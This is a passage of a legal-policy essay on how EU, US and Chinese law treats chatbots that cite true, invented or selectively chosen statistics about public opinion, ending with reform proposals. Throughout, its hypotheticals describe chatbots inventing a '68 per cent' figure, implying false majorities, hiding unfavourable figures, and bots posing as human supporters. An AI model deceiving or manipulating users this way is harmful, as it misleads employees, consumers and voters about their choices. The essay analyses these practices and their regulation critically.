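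The largest services have further duties. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI now has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of that function, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. These risks include harm to elections, so the assessment should cover any tendency to invent public support for candidates.

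The designation does not bring ChatGPT under Article 25, because a search engine is not an online platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation's effects to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company. One question is how to treat a conversation in which ChatGPT searches for a poll in one reply and estimates what people think without searching in the next.

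The Commission designated Reddit as a very large online platform on the same day. In its risk assessments, Reddit therefore has to consider deliberate manipulation of its service, which would include AI accounts that pose as members of the public.

The EU regulation on political advertising may also apply to the party's chatbot. It requires advertisers to label political advertisements and to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. The regulation makes the sender easier to identify, but the party could comply with it and still invent the 68 per cent figure.

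### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if three things are true:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

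If a bank's chatbot used the invented statistic to sell an investment, it would probably meet all three. The FTC generally presumes that an explicit claim is material, and the bank would be unlikely to include the figure unless it expected people to care. Significant harm is not required. As in Europe, the employer's case is less certain, because the FTC would have to treat an offer to staff as a consumer transaction. But US securities law also prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares.

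The FTC requires businesses to have a reasonable basis for factual claims *before* they make them. A bank whose chatbot guessed the figure 68 has broken this requirement even if the bank's records later show that 68 is correct, and a fact-checker would miss the violation. Under the EU directive, the bank could defend the figure by producing those records afterwards.

The hint would be deceptive if reasonable readers took it to mean, falsely, that most people like them had joined. Selective silence is harder to challenge. In a 1984 case about International Harvester's tractors, the FTC decided that staying silent without implying anything false was not deceptive, although it could be unfair. The employee in a department with low enrolment would probably have to argue unfairness, which requires substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid.

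The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or have no experience of the product, including ones written by AI. It also bans buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers, for commercial purposes if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. "Maria in accounts joined and has never regretted it" would break the rule if a seller had invented Maria. The rule probably doesn't cover a statement like "Of the 100 people in your department, 68 have joined," because it is neither a review nor one customer's testimonial.

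The FTC's powers concern commerce, and the First Amendment protects misleading political speech far more than misleading advertising. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude false statements in general from First Amendment protection. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. The party could therefore probably tell the voter that 68 per cent of her town supports its candidate without breaking federal law, although states have more room to punish lies about when or where to vote. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech when no person chose the words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does.

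State chatbot laws mostly address other dangers. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial when users might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It excludes chatbots that a business uses only for its own operations, which would probably include the employer's chatbot. New York has similar rules for AI companions. Texas prohibits AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

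An older California law, passed in 2018, comes closer. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about whether it is a bot in order to deceive them about the content of a message and influence a purchase or a vote. A crowd of bots posing as human supporters could break this law. The party's chatbot would comply if it clearly said it was a bot, even if it then invented a poll.

### China

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. The rules would prohibit using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. This could cover made-up claims about what others think or do, and the draft doesn't require significant harm. An office assistant that answers questions about a share plan would probably fall outside the rules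 unless it also offered some kind of emotional relationship. Companies have to follow the final measures, whose wording may differ from the draft.

China's commercial laws address claims about popularity more directly. Its Advertising Law treats an advertisement as false if it relies on made-up or unverifiable statistics or survey results. Its competition law bars businesses from making false or misleading claims about sales and user reviews, among other things. A seller's invented statistic would clearly be unlawful, though it is again unclear whether an employer's message to its staff is advertising. For the political version, the authorities could use broad bans on rumours and harmful false information, which give them much more discretion.

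### The four messages compared

The table shows an interpretation of how each set of rules applies. The entries for consumer and advertising law cover a case where a business uses the first three messages to sell an investment to the public.

| Rules | True statistic | Invented statistic | Hint | Political version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Lawful | Probably lawful without significant harm | Probably lawful | Open |
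| EU code for general-purpose AI | Outside | Outside | Outside | A risk for the developer to assess |
| EU consumer directive | Lawful if fairly presented | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if the seller cannot support it and it would affect decisions | Outside |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| FTC deception test | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if it implies a false majority | Outside |
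| FTC rule on reviews | Outside | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| US state chatbot laws | Outside | Outside | Outside | Unlawful in California if the bot hides what it is |
| China's commercial laws | Lawful | Unlawful | Open | Outside, but other bans may apply |

Some of these results follow directly from the legal texts. Consumer law does not apply to a party seeking votes, Article 25 binds only platforms, and an accurate answer to a question about enrolment is lawful everywhere. Deception alone also does not breach the AI Act.

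Courts or regulators will have to settle other questions. In the EU, these include whether the directive's list covers popularity, whether an employer can be a seller to its own staff, and whether harm to an election can count as significant harm under the AI Act. The question about employers matters most for the original example. If the employee is not a consumer, the directive might not cover the invented statistic, and the AI Act might not either, because the harm may not be significant. She would then have to rely on employment, contract or financial law, which differ from country to country.

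### Should the law go further?

The case for new rules is strongest where the user trusts the chatbot as an adviser and cannot check what it tells her. The employee is in that position, yet she may have less protection against invented figures than a shopper. A narrow change would extend the duty to provide evidence to any organisation that uses a chatbot to influence people's financial or medical decisions, even if it isn't selling anything. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), which sets out the federation's proposals for a planned EU consumer law, also covers the burden of proof.

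A chatbot that selectively cites true statistics needs a different remedy, since every figure it gives would pass an evidence check. Lawmakers could require an organisation to disclose that it has told a chatbot to promote a particular choice. The employee in a department with low enrolment would still not be told his department's figure, but he would have a reason to ask for it. Disclosure would also be easier to enforce than a ban on selective emphasis, because an inspector could compare the notice with the chatbot's instructions.

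The simplest argument against new legislation is that existing law already covers most invented statistics in ordinary sales. The Commission could remove some doubt by stating in its guidance that popularity claims fall under the consumer directive. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists guidance among the options for addressing manipulative design and notes that the Commission has already issued some. Norm messages also have small average effects, so the burden of a special regime might outweigh the harm it prevented.

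A broad ban on false claims about public opinion would carry a more serious risk, because honest reports of opinion are often uncertain. If a sound poll of 1,000 people finds that 52 per cent support a policy, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that true support is below half. A company that could be fined whenever "most people support this" turned out to be false might instruct its chatbot to report only large majorities, or never to mention polls. Users would then lose information that can correct pluralistic ignorance, as the true figure did for the young men in Riyadh.

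Such a ban would also let a government decide which claims about public opinion count as accurate. It could dismiss an unwelcome poll as misleading while tolerating exaggerated claims of support for its own policies. The danger is greatest where the law already prohibits vaguely defined rumours, but an elected government facing a close vote would be tempted too.

A rule about sources would avoid much of this. It would penalise a chatbot's operator for presenting a figure with no survey or records behind it, but not for citing an honest poll that turned out to be wrong. France already applies a similar principle to published election polls, which must include the pollster's name, the sample size and the margin of error. A party could meet such a requirement by having its chatbot name the poll behind a figure or state that there is none. In the United States, even this rule would face a First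 Amendment challenge, because it would compel political speakers to disclose something they might prefer to omit.
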